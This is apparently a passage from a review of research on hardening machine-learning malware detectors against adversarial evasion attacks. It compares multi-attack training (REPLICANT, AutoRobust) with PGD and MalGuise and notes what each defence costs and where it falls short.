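The combined detector did better against Kreuk than the detector trained on Kreuk alone, probably because Disp training also helps against Kreuk. The best detectors trained only on Disp or only on IPR did better than the combined detector against their own attacks, with Disp succeeding 9% of the time and IPR 7%. But those detectors trained on up to ten passes of the attack, and the combined one on at most five. With five passes, Disp succeeded 13% of the time against the Disp-only detector, almost the same as its 14% against the combined detector.

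This comparison is fairer than the Android ones, which gave the mixture more search steps than the methods it was compared with. Here, each detector trained on the same number of altered programs, about 220,000, and the combined detector's set included only about 73,000 from each attack. Since it had no extra examples, its advantage must come from the variety of the attacks. Its examples also took an average of 66 seconds each to produce, half as long as five passes of IPR.

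Lucas and colleagues applied each of the three attacks to a third of the examples. This is closer to averaging than to the max mixture, which would have required running all three attacks on every program. Tripling the computation would matter far more for these slow attacks than for attacks in feature space.

REPLICANT's broader protection could have come from either the variety of its examples or the strength of the attack, and one result suggests that strength matters. When Lucas and colleagues trained on randomly chosen changes of the same types, Disp still succeeded 78% of the time and Kreuk 79%, while IPR's success rate did not fall at all.

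Training on more extreme changes could also fail. A detector trained on Kreuk examples that added up to 5% to the file size caught only 17% of unaltered malware, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. Lucas and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign programs, and this detector separated malware from benign programs so poorly that at that threshold it missed most malware, altered or not. Training with additions of 1% worked much better, even against the larger additions.

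At the same false-positive rate, the combined detector also missed more unaltered malware, 8.8% compared with 3.9% before hardening. The Kreuk examples seem to be the main cause, because training on Disp or IPR alone raised the miss rate by less than two percentage points.

Lucas and colleagues then tested the detectors on programs altered in ways that none of the three attacks uses, such as renaming sections of the file. The combined detector caught 49% of these programs, compared with 23% for the original detector. This is some evidence that the training protects against unseen changes. However, they did not run this test on the single-attack detectors, so the improvement may not come from combining attacks. They also did not train a detector on two of the attacks and test it on the third.

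The results rest on 100 malicious programs, each attacked five times, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little. The programs were small and unpacked, and the original network had classified them correctly with high confidence. Lucas and colleagues ran the three attacks separately and did not test chaining them on one program, which greatly weakened the Android ensembles.

### Two attacks with no shared protection

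*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* found no such overlap between its two attacks. Its detector trains on malware from March to May 2024 and on 500 labelled programs from a more recent month, and learns to represent the two groups similarly. The study updated the detector five times, each time with a new month's programs, and tested each version on programs from the following month.

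The nine configurations were one undefended detector, six trained with PGD and two trained with MalGuise. PGD made small changes across all the pixels of the image that the detector makes from each file, so the altered image need not correspond to a working program. MalGuise altered the files themselves, guided only by the detector's score.

The table shows five of the nine. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the five months and three false-positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%). The two PGD rows are for training that altered both older and recent programs.

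| Training | PGD success, larger changes | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD, smaller changes | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD, larger changes | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise, recent programs only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, older and recent programs | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

When the attacker was limited to the smaller changes, PGD training with the same limit reduced PGD's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%. But MalGuise still succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained detectors, compared with 12.9% against the undefended one. These differences are small compared with the month-to-month variation. MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD.

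The study's explanation is that PGD changes every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. The Android detectors had a similar problem with attacks that changed thousands of features and attacks that changed only a few.

The detector trained against MalGuise on recent programs caught almost as much unaltered malware as the undefended detector, and each monthly update took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24. Adding altered versions of the older programs improved results against MalGuise by about two points, but it raised the update time to 18.4 hours and cut detection of unaltered malware by more than half.

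The success rates may be better than a real defender could expect. To compare the detectors on the same programs, the study attacked only malware that all nine caught. One of them caught less than a third of unaltered malware, so the shared set contained mostly easy cases. At the strictest threshold, one month's set had only 54 programs.

None of the nine configurations was trained on both attacks, so the study shows why a defender might want to train on both, but not whether one network could learn to resist them. It proposes keeping two specialised detectors and flagging a program if either flags it. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of benign programs, the pair would wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often their errors coincided. An attacker would have to evade both detectors with the same file, and the study leaves testing whether this is possible to future work.

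### When feature-space training misses the real attack

A mixture of feature-space attacks may also miss the changes that an attacker makes to real files. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, feature-space training barely helped against files altered by AIMED, an attack that uses a sandbox to check that its altered files still run. The paper also tested training on AIMED itself, retraining a random forest on 1,500 altered programs from one attack at a time.

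| Retrained on | Malware caught under AIMED (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 76.25 |
| PGD | 76.83 |
| Genetic search, without rules | 75.35 |
| Genetic search, with rules | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 95.24 |

Training on AIMED cut the share of malware missed from 23.75% to 4.76% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. One rule for the genetic search required the total number of imports to be at least as large as the number of listed imports.

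The study measured the angle between the changes AIMED made to a program and the changes each of the other attacks made to the same program. The average cosine similarity was 0.39, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The feature-space attacks moved programs at most about 2% of the way to the nearest benign program. AIMED moved them 42 times that distance on average, although a few extreme cases may dominate the figure.

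The failure is therefore weaker evidence about the Android mixtures than it might seem. Those mixtures allowed thousands of features to change completely, while PGD in this study made very small changes. A random forest has no gradient, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network. The study also made its examples only once, without attacking the retrained detector again. PAD's training avoids all three weaknesses, but no one has tested it against AIMED.

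Feature-space training sometimes works against realistic attacks. The same study trained networks to recognise traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). On one dataset, a realistic attack always fooled the undefended network but never fooled the PGD-trained one. On that dataset, PGD and the realistic attack moved examples in nearly the same direction and relied on the same feature.

PGD took 0.002 seconds for each malware example and AIMED took 45 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long. But extra feature-space examples did not help against AIMED, so a defender can't rely on PGD's speed to make up for training on the wrong kind of example.

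### Training on changes to a program's behaviour

In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues found a way to keep the changes realistic without altering a file for every example. Their method, AutoRobust, hardens a network that classifies sandbox reports and forms part of a commercial antivirus product. The reports list each program's actions in 13 categories, such as the files it wrote and the commands it ran.

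AutoRobust considers only changes to a report that a real program could cause. An attacker can add entries in every category and replace them in every category except API calls, where a replacement could break the program. AutoRobust rules out removing entries because that would require rewriting the source code. When a change affects several parts of the report, AutoRobust updates them together.

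As in the later work on REPLICANT, the defender alternated between training a reinforcement-learning attacker and retraining the detector on the reports that attacker had altered. Within several rounds, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

Editing reports made this practical because it took 45 hours, whereas running every altered program in the sandbox would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that a defender, unlike an attacker, doesn't need a working program, only the features that such a program would produce.

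They also offer a theorem that if the best possible attacker, limited to the permitted changes, succeeds with probability $1-p$, the detector is robust to those changes with probability $p$. This is close to a definition, because the attacker's average reward is its success rate. The difficult part is finding the best attacker, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. A success rate near zero could mean that no evading report exists, or that the attacker failed to find one.

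The data are also narrow. The 17,600 malicious programs came from only three families, chosen because their malicious behaviour doesn't need an internet connection. Modified programs from three families may be easier to detect than modified programs from the full range of malware.

AutoRobust uses one attacker that can make many kinds of change, instead of combining several attack algorithms. This approach suits a defender who can list everything an attacker might do to the input. Like training on REPLICANT, it offers no assurance about changes missing from the list.

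### Choosing attacks for a Windows mixture

The results from Lucas and colleagues are the best evidence that training against several attacks at once works for Windows detectors. One network withstood three different attacks on real files about as well as networks trained against each attack separately, without needing more training examples. The other studies suggest that the choice of attacks matters more than their number. Adding PGD examples to the training mixture, however many, would probably have done little against AIMED or MalGuise.

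Training with one pass of the Disp attack cut its success rate from 90% to 30%. Ten passes cut it to 9% but took more than three times as long. A defender with limited computing time would therefore do better to train against short versions of a few realistic attacks than a long version of one. The time saved on Disp could go to an attack that changes a different part of the file.

It is not yet known whether training on a mixture of attacks can protect a detector against attacks as different as PGD and MalGuise. To answer this for the drift-adaptive detector, researchers could train one network on both attacks and compare it, at the same false-positive rate, with two networks that are each trained on one attack. The result might not hold for other detectors, since even an undefended image-based network stopped most of the MalGuise attacks that defeated MalConv.
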